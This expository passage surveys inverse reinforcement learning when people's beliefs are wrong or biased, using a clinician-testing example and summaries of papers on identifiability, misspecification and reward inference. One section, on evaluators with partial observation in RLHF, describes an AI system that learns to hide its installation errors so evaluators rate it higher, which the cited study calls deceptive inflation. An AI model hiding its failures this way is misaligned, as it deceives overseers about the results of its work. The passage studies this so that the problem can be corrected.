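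When an analyst wrongly assumes that beliefs are correct, they mistake errors in belief for preferences, and their predictions can then be wrong too. Suppose that an analyst mistakes the misinformed clinician for a tolerant one with correct beliefs and a loss of 27, and the hospital subsidises tests so that each one subtracts 0.75 instead of 1. The analyst would predict that the clinician will start to wait for a lead of three, but she would still stop at two. If the hospital instead published the true accuracy of the tests, the analyst would predict no change, but the clinician would start to wait for a lead of three.

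Some predictions are reliable even when the reward is ambiguous, which Rawat and Rust see as grounds for cautious optimism. Shaped rewards all predict the same response to a subsidy because a subsidy doesn't change the dynamics. False beliefs can still make predictions unreliable, since the misinformed and tolerant clinicians behave identically before the subsidy but differently after it.

### Keeping beliefs near the truth

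A compromise is to let beliefs differ from the truth but penalise the difference. Wei and colleagues did this by giving a weight, λ, to how well the subjective dynamics predict what really happened. This rules out the wildest explanations, but it also makes people look better informed than they are. If the hospital fixes the loss at 36 and the clinician makes no random errors, her habit of stopping at two is consistent with any believed accuracy from about 75% to 96%. The penalty selects 75%, the value nearest the truth, although she believes 80%. If the analyst has to estimate the loss as well, the penalty selects an accuracy of 70% and a loss below 32, which makes her look tolerant rather than misinformed. More records would not correct either result.

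The tennis study involves the same compromise. Anderson and colleagues fitted the probabilities they interpret as beliefs to the outcomes of the serves as well as their directions, which corresponds to a λ of 1. The players' real beliefs may therefore be further from the truth than the estimates are. An analyst could choose λ on better grounds if someone collected separate evidence of how well people know their environment.

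### Changing the conditions

Another approach is to observe the same person under different dynamics. If her reward stays the same, that reward has to explain her choices in every environment. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, work out when this is enough to identify the reward. They assume that the agent chooses by softmax over soft values and that the analyst knows the agent's temperature and discount factor.

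They start with one environment. Softmax choice gives each action the probability exp((Q(s, a) − V(s)) / τ). Taking logarithms and writing out Q gives

R(s, a) = τ log π(a | s) + V(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

The analyst knows everything on the right except V. Cao and colleagues prove that any choice of values for V gives a reward that reproduces the policy exactly. A problem with ten states therefore leaves ten numbers undetermined.

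Now suppose that the agent faces environments A and B with the same reward. Each environment gives an expression for R, and setting the two equal gives

τ log( π_A(a | s) / π_B(a | s) ) = V_B(s) − V_A(s) + γ Σ [ T_A(s′ | s, a) V_A(s′) − T_B(s′ | s, a) V_B(s′) ]

Each combination of state and action gives one equation, but each state has only two unknown values, so ten states and three actions give 30 linear equations in 20 unknowns. The equations determine the reward up to a constant if the environments differ enough, but when the environments are too similar, small errors in the estimated policies can lead to large errors in the reward. If the equations have no solution, one of the assumptions is wrong.

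The proof works only if the agent knows both environments. V_A and V_B are the values the agent expects, so the dynamics in the equations must be the ones it believes in. If the analyst doesn't know these beliefs, a second environment adds up to 270 unknown beliefs but only 20 known choice probabilities. Reddy and colleagues avoided this problem by changing the reward, which they knew, while the person's beliefs stayed the same.

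Suppose the hospital switches to a test that is right 60% of the time and labels it correctly. The tolerant clinician believes the label and still stops at a lead of two. The range of losses that fit her behaviour then narrows from 11–32 to 19–32.

A colleague with a loss of 36 thinks that every test is ten percentage points more accurate than its label says. He stops at two with the old test and at three with the new one. If he believed the labels, his loss would have to be below 32 to explain the first choice and above 33 to explain the second. No single loss fits both choices, so the analyst can tell that something is wrong. But a clinician who thinks that all tests are 80% accurate, regardless of label, stops at two both times, and the analyst would mistake her for a tolerant clinician who believes the labels.

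Changing the stakes avoids this difficulty, because nobody has to learn new dynamics. The three clinicians respond at different points as tests become cheaper:

| What a test subtracts | Tolerant stops at | Misinformed stops at | Over-reacting stops at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

The tolerant clinician changes first because she was already closest to ordering another test. The over-reacting clinician changes last because she is very sure of her diagnosis and expects to learn little from another test. An analyst who considered only these three explanations could tell them apart from behaviour alone. But real clinicians could have any combination of loss, believed accuracy and reaction to evidence, and some of those combinations would respond to the subsidies in the same way.

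New environments also take time and money, so it helps to choose them well. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a robotics laboratory that can easily change an object's friction but needs a skilled operator for every demonstration. Their method first cycles through all the available dynamics to estimate the reward roughly. It then repeatedly picks the dynamics under which the expert's behaviour would reveal most about the parts of the reward that remain uncertain. After n rounds, the loss from relying on the estimated reward in any of these environments is roughly proportional to 1/n, regardless of the number of environments. In their experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives.

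Villin and colleagues assume that the expert behaves optimally under whatever dynamics the method picks, apart from softmax noise with a known temperature. The error grows in proportion to how far the expert falls short of this assumption. This could be a serious limitation with people, since the most informative environments may be unfamiliar ones, where people's beliefs are least reliable.

### Learning the bias from many tasks

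All of these methods require the analyst to specify in advance how people may go wrong. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested whether a computer could learn this from data instead. They simulated people who crossed grids to collect rewards. Some planned perfectly, some were short-sighted or discounted the future inconsistently, and some overestimated or underestimated the chance that their moves would succeed. The researchers replaced the usual planning equations with a neural network that takes a grid and a reward and returns a policy. Training adjusts the network until its policies match the behaviour, so it can learn biases that the analyst did not specify.

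Armstrong and Mindermann's argument implies that this cannot work from behaviour alone, because the network could learn to ignore the reward. Shah and colleagues therefore assumed that a person has the same bias in every task. In one version, they also assumed that the analyst knows the reward in some tasks. The network learns the bias from those tasks, then stays fixed while the computer infers the other rewards. In another version, the analyst knows none of the rewards but assumes that people are close to optimal. The network first learns to plan well, and the computer then adjusts the network and the rewards together.

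Shah and colleagues found that learning the bias could lead to more accurate inferred rewards than assuming the wrong bias. However, the neural network planned less accurately than an exact algorithm, and this loss outweighed the benefit of learning the bias. They recommended combining learning from data with what researchers already know about human biases. Neural networks have improved greatly since 2019, so the loss from imprecise planning might now be smaller, but the method would still need the other assumptions.

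A perfect network could predict what a clinician would do under any reward, and so help to infer what she wants. But the hospital could not use it to find out whether she overrates the tests or over-reacts to their results, because the network represents all her errors together.

### Modelling what an evaluator believes

Sometimes an analyst has to interpret people's judgements about another agent's behaviour. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method for training AI systems, people compare examples of what a system did, and the analyst infers a reward from their comparisons. These evaluators may not see everything that happened. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) ask what an analyst who knows the evaluators' beliefs can learn in this case.

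Let G(h) be the total reward of a complete history, h, of what the system did. The evaluator sees only an observation, o, and gives each history a probability B(h | o). She values the observation at

Σ B(h | o) G(h), where the sum is over all histories

and chooses between two observations by the softmax formula. With a known temperature, unlimited comparisons determine these sums up to a constant. If we write B as a matrix and G as a column of numbers, the comparisons determine the product BG.

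So we can add any column of numbers K to G without changing the feedback, as long as BK = 0. The set of all such columns is called the kernel of B. But the total rewards have to be sums of the rewards along each history, and not every K is consistent with this. Apart from the constant, the remaining ambiguity consists of the columns in the kernel of B that a change in the reward function could add to G.

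For example, suppose that a system installs software and can hide its error messages. When the evaluator sees a clean log, she thinks there is a 90% chance that the installation worked and a 10% chance that the system hid a failure. Comparing clean logs with logs that contain an error reveals only

0.9 × G(success) + 0.1 × G(hidden failure) − G(visible failure)

Adding 1 to G(success) and subtracting 9 from G(hidden failure) does not affect this quantity, so the analyst cannot tell from the feedback how much worse a hidden failure is than a success. If the analyst also knows that the reward depends only on whether the software works, both kinds of failure must have the same total reward. This rules out that change to G and removes the ambiguity.

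An analyst who forgets that evaluators can't see everything would give a hidden failure the same reward as a success. A system trained on that reward would benefit from hiding its errors, a behavior Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation.

The remedy depends on having the right B. Suppose the evaluator never suspects hidden failures, but the analyst assumes that she gives them a 10% chance. The analyst will then overestimate by 11% how much better a success is than a failure. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, argue that the analyst does not need an exact model of the evaluator's beliefs if a more flexible model covers the correct one. They suggest building such a model from the internal representations of large AI models, but describe this as a preliminary proposal.

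### Asking people what they expect

The most direct way to learn about someone's beliefs is to ask. Charles Manski argued in *Measuring Expectations* (2004) that economists should collect people's subjective probabilities and combine them with data on choices, instead of assuming rational expectations. He pointed to surveys in which most respondents were willing and able to answer questions such as how likely they were to lose their job. But the answers are often round numbers, and 50% may mean that the person has no idea.

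Paying people for accurate answers encourages them to think, but it brings back the problem of state-dependent utility. The woman whose husband is paralysed may value a dollar more if he recovers, which affects any bet she makes on his recovery. Tsakas proposes asking her about something else, which he calls a proxy. A suitable proxy is related to her husband's recovery, has known odds, and does not matter to her once she knows whether he has recovered.

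In his example, the husband has a 50% chance of receiving a new drug in a trial and otherwise gets a placebo. The researcher asks his wife how likely it is that he received the drug if he recovers, and how likely if he does not. Within each question his health is fixed, so a dollar is worth the same to her whether he got the drug or the placebo, and she has no reason to distort her answers. Suppose she says 80% and 40%. If x is her overall probability that he recovers, the two answers must average out to the known 50%:

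0.8x + 0.4(1 − x) = 0.5

This gives x = 0.25. The probability that he gets the placebo and recovers is 0.25 × 0.2, or 0.05. Since he has a 50% chance of getting the placebo, her belief that he will recover without the drug is 0.05 ÷ 0.5, or 10%. She would have held the same belief without a trial.

Her preferences follow from the same calculation. She was indifferent to an insurance contract that would imply a 90% chance of recovery if money were worth the same to her whether or not he recovered. If she believes the chance is 10%, a dollar must be worth 81 times as much to her if he recovers as if he doesn't.

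These conclusions are sensitive to small errors in her answer. If she had said 75% instead of 80%, the estimated chance of recovery would be 14%, and a dollar would be worth 54 times as much. If she had said 85%, the estimated chance would be 7%, and a dollar would be worth 126 times as much.

The researcher also has to choose the proxy carefully. If the drug has side effects, the wife may care whether her husband took it even after he recovers. Tsakas acknowledges that choices can sometimes show that such assumptions are false but can never verify them. He compares the method to instrumental variables in statistics, which also replace an implausible assumption with one that is easier to defend. When there is no trial, a researcher could tell the wife that a doctor has predicted recovery but has a 50% chance of being a charlatan, and ask how likely the doctor is to be genuine in each case.

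The method separates beliefs from preferences but assumes that people update correctly. Tsakas says that researchers could adjust it for people who do not, using extra data on how those people update. Without this adjustment, the error could be large. If the wife believed the chance of recovery was 10% but under-reacted to evidence with a b of 0.5, her answers would be about 67% and 45%, and the researcher would conclude that she believed the chance was 16%.

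In the clinic, the next test result is a good proxy because it is related to the patient's condition, and a clinician who already knew that condition would have little reason to care about the result. Its odds are not public, but the hospital can ask the three clinicians how often the tests are right and then, after two positive results, how likely the next one is to be positive. Each clinician's forecast depends only on her belief that the patient is ill and the accuracy she attributes to the tests, so the hospital can work out that belief from her two answers.

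| Clinician | Accuracy of the tests | Chance that the next test is positive | Implied belief in illness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformed | 80% | 76% | 94% |
| Over-reacting | 70% | 68% | 94% |
| Tolerant | 70% | 64% | 84% |

The hospital can tell the three clinicians apart from their forecasts alone, but not from their ordinary decisions. It would need fairly precise answers, because those of the over-reacting and tolerant clinicians differ by only four percentage points. If individual answers were off by about ten points, at random in either direction, averaging a hundred of them would reduce the typical error to about one point.

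One forecast would not be enough to tell the explanations apart if the hospital considered more than these three. A clinician who thinks the tests are slightly more than 73% accurate and assigns a loss of 33 to a wrong diagnosis also stops at two and forecasts 68%. The hospital could distinguish her from her over-reacting colleague by asking the question about accuracy.

Both questions assume that clinicians act on the beliefs they report. A clinician might remember the 70% figure from the manufacturer's leaflet and repeat it when asked, but trust the tests more than that when treating a patient. The simulated patients would help detect this. If a clinician's answers are correct and she accepts the stated score, she should wait for a lead of three. If she still stops at two, either her answers do not describe the beliefs she acts on, or she is making a mistake elsewhere in her planning.

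## How the richer models compare with noisy optimality in tests

A richer model of behaviour is worth the added complexity only if it does some task better than noisy optimality. That task may be predicting what someone will do, inferring the reward behind their behaviour, or helping them get what they want. A model can do well at one of these and fail at another.

Suppose the clinician has correct beliefs, assigns a loss of 36 to a wrong diagnosis and chooses by softmax at a temperature of 1. She then declares at a lead of 2 in 41% of cases. An analyst knows everything about her except this loss and how accurate she thinks the tests are. The analyst guesses the accuracy she believes in and picks the loss that reproduces the 41%.

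| Accuracy the analyst attributes to her | Loss the analyst infers |
|---|---|
| 65% | 34 |
| 70% (correct) | 36 |
| 75% | 42 |
| 80% | 58 |

Every row predicts her decisions at a lead of two perfectly, but the last one overstates her loss by 60%. This error doesn't change the hospital's advice when tests are right 70% of the time, because waiting for a lead of three is then best for any loss between about 32 and 74. But if the hospital bought tests that were right 80% of the time, a clinician with a loss of 36 should stop at two. An analyst who had inferred a loss of 58 would tell her to wait for three, which would lower the value of her policy by 0.51 per patient.

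Researchers can check a prediction against what people do next, and check assistance against how well people perform with it. An inferred reward is harder to check because nobody knows a real person's reward for certain. Chan and colleagues point out that experimenters who tried to learn real people's rewards would have to interpret what people did or said, and could be wrong about those people's biases. Most tests of reward inference therefore use simulated people, whose rewards the researchers set.

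### Noise or wrong inference in perception

Perception experiments are useful for finding the source of errors because the experimenter controls exactly what a person sees. *Not Noisy, Just Wrong* (Beck, Ma and colleagues, 2012) argues that neuroscientists blame too much of the variability in behaviour on noise in the brain. In its example, a politician receives weekly approval ratings from two companies, one of which polls 900 people and the other 100. The best estimate gives the two ratings weights of 0.9 and 0.1, but a politician who thinks the samples are equal will take a plain average. If true approval stays at 60%, the best estimate has a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points and the plain average one of 2.6. The extra variability comes from a fixed rule based on a false belief about the sample sizes, with no noise in the calculation.

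Beck and colleagues also simulated two detectors that judged which way a striped pattern was tilted. One had the right filter for the pattern, while the other was tuned to stripes of a different width. With the same slight noise in the image, the second detector's responses varied 54 times as much. In a simulated network of neurons, adding more neurons averaged out the internal noise but did not reduce the errors from a wrong rule. They conclude that wrong inference is probably the main source of error in complex tasks, where the brain has to approximate. They base this on simulations and earlier findings, and ran no new experiment on people.

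The same thing can happen with the clinician who has base-rate neglect (a = 0.5). After two positive results and one negative, her belief in illness is 45% if the negative result came last, 65% if it came second and 74% if it came first. If she had to decide at that point, she would declare the patient healthy in the first case and ill in the other two. An analyst who recorded only the lead of positive over negative results would see her make different decisions in the same situation and would infer a high temperature, although she never chooses at random.

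*Computational Precision of Mental Inference as Critical Source of Human Choice Suboptimality* (Drugowitsch, Wyart and colleagues, 2016) measured the sources of error separately in three experiments, with 57 people in the final analysis. In each trial, a person saw a series of 2 to 16 tilted patterns, or "cards", at about three per second, and then said which of two or three decks the cards came from. Each deck favoured a different tilt, but the decks overlapped so much that a single card was weak evidence. An ideal observer would add up the log likelihoods of all the cards for each deck and choose the deck with the highest total.

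Noise in the final choice has the same variance after 2 cards as after 16. But if every update of the belief has its own random error, the variances add up:

total variance after n cards ≈ σ_choice² + n × σ_inference²

Drugowitsch and colleagues found that variability grew almost in proportion to the number of cards, which noise in the choice cannot explain. Errors in seeing the cards would also build up, but they could produce the results only if people's thresholds for judging tilt were around 20 degrees, and a separate test put the threshold at 2.4 degrees. When the researchers fitted all three sources of variability together, inference accounted for 89% of the variability in the first experiment and 96% in the second. The choice stage, modelled as a softmax over the log probabilities of the decks, accounted for only 5.5% and 3.2%.

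A clinician with this kind of error would be less reliable after a long series of tests than after a short one with the same lead. Suppose that each result adds a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5 to her log odds. With a lead of 2, the chance that she considers the patient more likely to be healthy is under 1% after two tests and about 12% after eight. A softmax clinician would be equally reliable in both cases because her choice probabilities depend only on the lead.

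These results count against softmax choice as an account of where errors arise, but they also limit how much a model of systematic bias could explain. In the third experiment, people unknowingly saw the same series of cards more than once. Someone with a fixed but wrong rule would give the same answer each time, whereas random errors would make the answers vary. Drugowitsch and colleagues attributed 33% of the suboptimality to fixed biases with two decks and 37% with three. The biases they could identify, mainly giving too much weight to recent cards and to tilts close to vertical or horizontal, explained 72% of the fixed part with two decks and 46% with three, or 23% and 17% of all suboptimality. No model of fixed biases could predict the remaining two-thirds, which was equivalent to losing about 30% of the information in each card.

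The two papers conflict less than they seem to. Beck and colleagues expected wrong inference to dominate in complex tasks, and this task was simple, with a display that always showed which tilts belonged to which deck. Repeating the cards also cannot reveal every effect of a wrong rule, because if the rule amplifies small fluctuations in the brain, the result will differ each time and look random. A notice from the Drugowitsch Lab (2020) describes later work on how variability can result from suboptimal assumptions instead of neuronal noise.

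Random errors can also occur alongside false beliefs. In *Human noise blindness drives suboptimal cognitive inference*, Herce Castañón, Moran and colleagues (2019) tested whether people allow for noise in what they see but not for the noise their own reasoning adds. They ran six experiments in which people judged the average tilt of several striped patterns, and concluded that overlooking the noise in their reasoning causes people to make errors. A clinician who made this mistake would treat her running tally of the results as exact. She would tend to reach her threshold too early, because random errors would move her belief as readily as real evidence.

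### When a bias reveals more than good planning

Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman studied reward inference for people with false beliefs and inconsistent plans in *Learning the preferences of ignorant, inconsistent agents* (2016). Chan and colleagues later compared the effects of many biases on the inferred reward. They built 20 random decision problems with ten states and two actions, and gave their simulated people one of 64 possible rewards. They then applied Bayes' rule to up to 30 steps of behaviour and measured the log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true reward, where lower is better. Ignoring the behaviour and treating all 64 rewards as equally likely would give a log loss of log 64, or 4.16.

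When the analyst had the correct model of the person, every bias except a distorted sense of gains and losses led to better inferences than perfect rationality did, at least at some strength. With 30 steps of behaviour, optimism at the right strength gave the best results.

This happens because a rational person may behave the same way under many different rewards. An ideal clinician waits for a lead of 3 whether her loss is 36 or 50, so even unlimited records would not reveal which it is. A softmax clinician with a temperature of 1 declares at a lead of 2 in 41% of cases if her loss is 36 but in only 16% if it is 50, so how often she makes this mistake indicates how much she minds a wrong diagnosis.

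Chan and colleagues express this through mutual information, the amount of uncertainty about the reward, θ, that the analyst would lose by learning the person's whole policy:

I(θ; policy) = H(θ) − H(θ | policy)

H is the entropy, a measure of uncertainty. With N possible rewards, the mutual information cannot exceed log N. They prove two propositions:

- There is a family of decision problems, with state spaces of any size, in which some deterministic irrational planner has a mutual information of log N and the rational planner has a mutual information of 0.
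- There is a family of problems with one state and two actions, and with N as large as one likes, in which a softmax planner has a mutual information of log N and the rational planner has a mutual information of 0.

Both propositions show only that such problems exist. The second also requires knowing the temperature and the exact choice probabilities, which would take unlimited data to learn.

Chan and colleagues found the same effect in a simulation of a car merging into traffic, with four possible rewards. A driver who planned seven steps ahead behaved much the same under all four, and the log loss was 1.383, barely better than the 1.386 for a blind guess. A driver who planned only three steps ahead went off the road to overtake if she valued speed enough, and the log loss fell to 0.690. That drop roughly corresponds to raising the probability given to the true reward from 25% to 50%.

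These gains depend on using the right model. When the analyst assumed softmax choice for everyone, the inferences were often so poor that it would have been better to ignore the behaviour. For example, a short-sighted person on a grid may walk to a small reward nearby because she does not plan far enough ahead to reach a larger one. An analyst who assumes softmax choice will conclude that she values the two rewards about equally. In many cases, the analyst only needed to get the type of bias right, not its strength. Confusing two forms of short-sightedness also did less damage than ignoring short-sightedness.

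The comparison may exaggerate the harm from assuming softmax choice. Chan and colleagues fixed the assumed model's temperature at 0.1, which makes errors by the person unlikely and leads the analyst to confident conclusions. Log loss penalises such conclusions severely when they are wrong. An analyst who estimated the temperature from the data would probably have inferred a higher one for a biased person and been less certain of the wrong reward.

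### How much a small error in the model matters

No model of a person will ever be exact, so reward inference is useful only if it can tolerate small errors in the model. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves that small errors can make the inferred reward badly wrong, but also gives conditions that rule this out.

Hong and colleagues consider a person who has a reward with parameters θ\* and follows a policy π\*. The analyst assumes a different policy, π̃, and infers the parameters θ̃ that make the demonstrations most probable under π̃. They measure the error in the model by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D(π\* ‖ π̃), and the error in the reward by the squared distance between θ̃ and θ\*. They assume that the correct model would identify a single reward.

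Their negative theorem applies to any decision problem with continuous actions, any assumed model, any set of demonstrations and any ε above zero. There is always a true policy π\* for which all of the following hold:

- The divergence D(π\*(· | s; θ) ‖ π̃(· | s; θ)) is below ε, even at the worst state s and reward θ.
- Every demonstrated action is the most likely one in its state under π\* and the true reward.
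- The squared error ‖θ̃ − θ\*‖² is more than half of the largest squared distance between any two possible rewards.

The proof constructs a person whose behavior is unusual only at the actions in the data. When actions are continuous, a narrow spike in probability at one action barely changes the overall policy, but it can completely change which reward best explains that action. Real people have no reason to be biased at exactly the actions an analyst happens to observe.

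The positive theorem rules out such spikes by requiring both policies to be strongly log-concave in the reward parameters. This means that the logarithm of each action's probability must curve downwards as the parameters change, at a rate of at least some c above zero. Roughly, if raising the reward for chocolate has made someone less likely to choose vanilla, raising it further cannot make her more likely to choose vanilla again. Under this condition,

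E ‖θ̃ − θ\*‖² ≤ (2 / c) × E D(π\*(· | s; θ\*) ‖ π̃(· | s; θ\*))

where the expectation on the left is over sets of demonstrations and the one on the right is over the states the person visits.

Hong and colleagues then bound the divergence for particular biases. Suppose that the person and the model both use softmax choice with soft values, but with different beliefs about the dynamics. The expected divergence is then at most

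2 × |A| × R_max × Δ ÷ (1 − γ)²

where |A| is the number of actions, R_max is a limit on the size of the rewards, and Δ is the largest total difference between the two sets of probabilities for the next state. If the person and the model differ only in their discount factors, γ\* and γ̃, the bound is

2 × |A| × R_max × |γ̃ − γ\*| ÷ ((1 − γ̃)(1 − γ\*))

These bounds are too loose to be useful in the clinic. With three actions, rewards of up to 36 and a discount factor of 0.95, an error of one percentage point in the chance of a positive result gives a Δ of 0.02 and a bound of 1,728. Even a model that gave each of the clinician's choices a probability of one in a million would have a divergence of at most 14. The constant c is also a problem, because at a lead of 0 the clinician almost always orders a test whether her loss is 36 or 50, so the logarithm of that probability hardly curves. This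 makes c close to zero and 2/c very large.

Hong and colleagues conclude that the inferred reward improves steadily as the model of people improves. Their theorem shows only that the upper limit on the error falls, so the actual error may still rise. In their simulations, however, both fell. The simulations covered people who underestimated the randomness of a grid, people who discounted the future too heavily, and Lunar Lander players who misjudged their engines or were still learning the game.

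They also collected Lunar Lander demonstrations from ten people and trained a program to imitate their pooled play. The people tended not to allow for gravity and often crashed before moving far enough sideways. The only unknown in the reward was the position of the landing pad, which they inferred by modeling the players as a mixture of near-optimal play and the imitation program. The inferred position became more accurate as the imitation program's share of the mixture rose.

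The inference never failed suddenly in this test, which is reassuring. But the assumed model improved by moving straight towards the right answer, which researchers who don't know that answer cannot do. They usually add one bias at a time. If two errors have been cancelling out, as optimism and resistance to belief change did in the one-test clinic, correcting only one could make the inferred reward less accurate.

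### A driver who overlooks ice

Some false beliefs come from what people leave out of their plans. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, model a driver who chooses a set of objects, C, to keep in mind at the start of a trip. The driver then plans perfectly as if no other objects existed. Each possible set has the score

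V(C) − |C| + H(C)

where V(C) is the real value of the resulting plan, |C| is the number of objects in the set, and H(C) represents habits of noticing or ignoring certain things. The driver picks a set by softmax over these scores. The model of latent inference budgets limits how long an agent plans, whereas this one limits what the agent plans with.

Banerjee and colleagues tested whether ordinary inverse reinforcement learning could explain such a driver. On a small grid, reaching the goal added 100, hitting a traffic cone subtracted 10, and hitting a parked car subtracted 100 and ended the trip. Ice had no reward of its own but made the car slip sideways 40% of the time. The simulated driver tended to ignore ice and notice cones. The researchers recorded 100 trips and fitted a model of a driver who sees everything. They gave this model the true rewards and fitted an added reward for driving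 on ice, a temperature, a rate of completely random choices and a discount factor.

Even with all of these adjustments, the fitted driver was much more erratic than the original and sometimes failed to reach the goal. The original driver crossed two patches of ice between the cones about equally often, but the fitted one crossed the first and largely avoided the second.

This shows that a plausible reward combined with random error may fail to predict a biased person's behaviour, but Banerjee and colleagues picked this road layout to demonstrate the failure and limited the reward to a bonus for ice. A separate reward for every move on every square could have matched how often the driver made each move, as the log-probability reward did for the clinician, though it would have been useless on another road. The inattentive driver also keeps the same picture of the road for a whole trip, while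 the fitted driver makes a fresh random choice at every step, so part of the gap may reflect consistency rather than attention. Applying the softmax formula to whole policies, as Laidlaw and Dragan do, would have given a stronger competing model.

Banerjee and colleagues then tried to estimate the habits of 1,000 simulated drivers from 125 trips each. The estimates were good for ice and cones but worse for parked cars. Hitting a parked car is so serious that even drivers with a strong habit of ignoring parked cars usually kept them in mind. A bias may therefore be hardest to infer from behaviour when the stakes are high enough to override it, although it could still matter when the driver misjudges the stakes.

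In a more realistic simulation based on ten recorded traffic scenes, the method recovered three habits from as little as about 12 minutes of driving per driver. These drivers were also simulated, and the method started with the right family of habits, as bounded rational control did in the simulated-diagnosis test.

### Inferring rewards without a model of the errors

Another option is to avoid describing people's errors and only limit their size. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, ask the analyst to state how far each demonstrator, k, may fall short of the best possible value. A reward r is feasible if, for every demonstrator,

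(best possible value under r) − (value of demonstrator k's policy under r) ≤ ε_k

The method finds the set of all feasible rewards. Adding a demonstrator can shrink this set but never enlarge it.

In the clinic, if an analyst assumes that the clinician who stops at two is ideal, they will infer a loss between about 11 and 32, which excludes the true value of 36. If the analyst allows her to fall short of ideal by up to 0.5 per patient, the range widens to 8 to 38. With the same allowance, a colleague who stops at three could have any loss between 25 and 89. If both clinicians have the same reward, their loss must be between 25 and 38. The analyst can narrow the range this way without specifying what kind of mistake either clinician makes.

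Kim and colleagues prove two guarantees. Both assume that the stated limits do not exclude any correct reward. Let d be the discounted share of time that a policy spends on each action in each state, and let d\* be the same for the ideal policy. Under any feasible reward, the ideal policy falls short of the best possible value by at most

min over (d, ε) of [ ‖d − d\*‖₁ + ε ]

where (d, ε) ranges over all weighted averages of the demonstrators and their limits, and ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute differences. The feasible set is therefore accurate if some mixture of the demonstrators is close to ideal and has a small limit.

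The other guarantee keeps the shortfall within δ, even without a near-ideal demonstrator, if the demonstrators can show that every reward leading to a larger shortfall is wrong. For each such reward, there must be a correct reward under which some demonstrator comes within δ of the stated limit, and switching from the correct reward to the wrong one must benefit the ideal policy more than that demonstrator's policy.

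Kim and colleagues also prove that their method can succeed where two standard ones fail: maximum-entropy inference with a different temperature for each demonstrator, and inferring rewards from a ranking of the demonstrators. For each standard method there is a constant C > 0 such that finite datasets can make the bound above arbitrarily small while every reward the method could infer still yields an ideal policy at least C below the best value. Like the negative theorem of Hong and colleagues, this result relies on specially constructed cases, so it doesn't show how often the standard methods fail in practice. Kim and colleagues report that their method also did better in experiments on grids and on fine-tuning language models.

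The main difficulty is choosing the limits. The clinician who stops at two falls short by 0.32 per patient. If the analyst set her limit at 0.2, her range would end at about 34 and exclude the true loss. The analyst can't calculate her shortfall in advance, because it depends on her reward, which the analyst is trying to find. A higher limit is less likely to exclude the true reward, but it may leave so many feasible rewards that the analyst learns little.

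### The case for the simpler model

*Suboptimal human inference can invert the bias-variance trade-off* describes how complex strategies for drawing conclusions from evidence tend to have less systematic error but are more sensitive to irrelevant variation. Analysts face the same trade-off when they choose a model of a person. Adding a bias to the model might capture a real pattern in the data or only fit chance variation.

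A common safeguard is the Bayesian information criterion, which Drugowitsch and colleagues used to compare their models. For each parameter in a model, it subtracts ½ log n from the log probability the model gives the data, where n is the number of observed choices. With 1,000 choices, the penalty is about 3.5, so an extra parameter has to make the data about 32 times as probable to be worth including.

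If the analyst knows the reward, a real bias can pass this test after only a few decisions. Suppose the clinician thinks the tests are 80% accurate, assigns a loss of 36 to a wrong diagnosis and has a temperature of 1. She declares at a lead of 2 in 62% of cases, whereas a softmax model with correct beliefs predicts 41%. On average, about 16 of these decisions are enough to justify adding her believed accuracy to the model.

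If the analyst does not know the loss, the believed accuracy may never be worth including as a parameter. A softmax clinician with correct beliefs and a loss of about 24 also declares at a lead of 2 in 62% of cases. Once the loss is free to vary, adding the believed accuracy does not improve the fit to these decisions, so the criterion selects the simpler model, which infers the wrong reward. Decisions at other leads could help distinguish the models only if the observed clinician's errors followed the softmax formula closely. The criterion makes predictions more reliable by guarding against overfitting, but it does not guard against inferring the wrong reward.

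Assuming a wrong bias can do at least as much harm as missing a real one. If the clinician believes the tests are 80% accurate and the analyst assumes she knows the true figure, the analyst infers a loss of 24 instead of 36. If she knows the true figure and the analyst assumes she believes 80%, the analyst infers a loss of 58. The richer model is therefore safer only if there is good evidence for the bias, such as the clinician's answer when the hospital asks how accurate the tests are.

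A more flexible model would not need this evidence in advance, but it would need more data and might plan less accurately. Shah and colleagues had this problem when they tried to learn people's biases from many tasks with a neural network.

The Lunar Lander study is the strongest evidence in favour of using a richer model to help people. A model that assumes correct beliefs would have given no reason to replace any of the players' actions. With noisy optimality, this form of help would therefore have been the same as no assistance, and players crashed much more often in the rounds without assistance.
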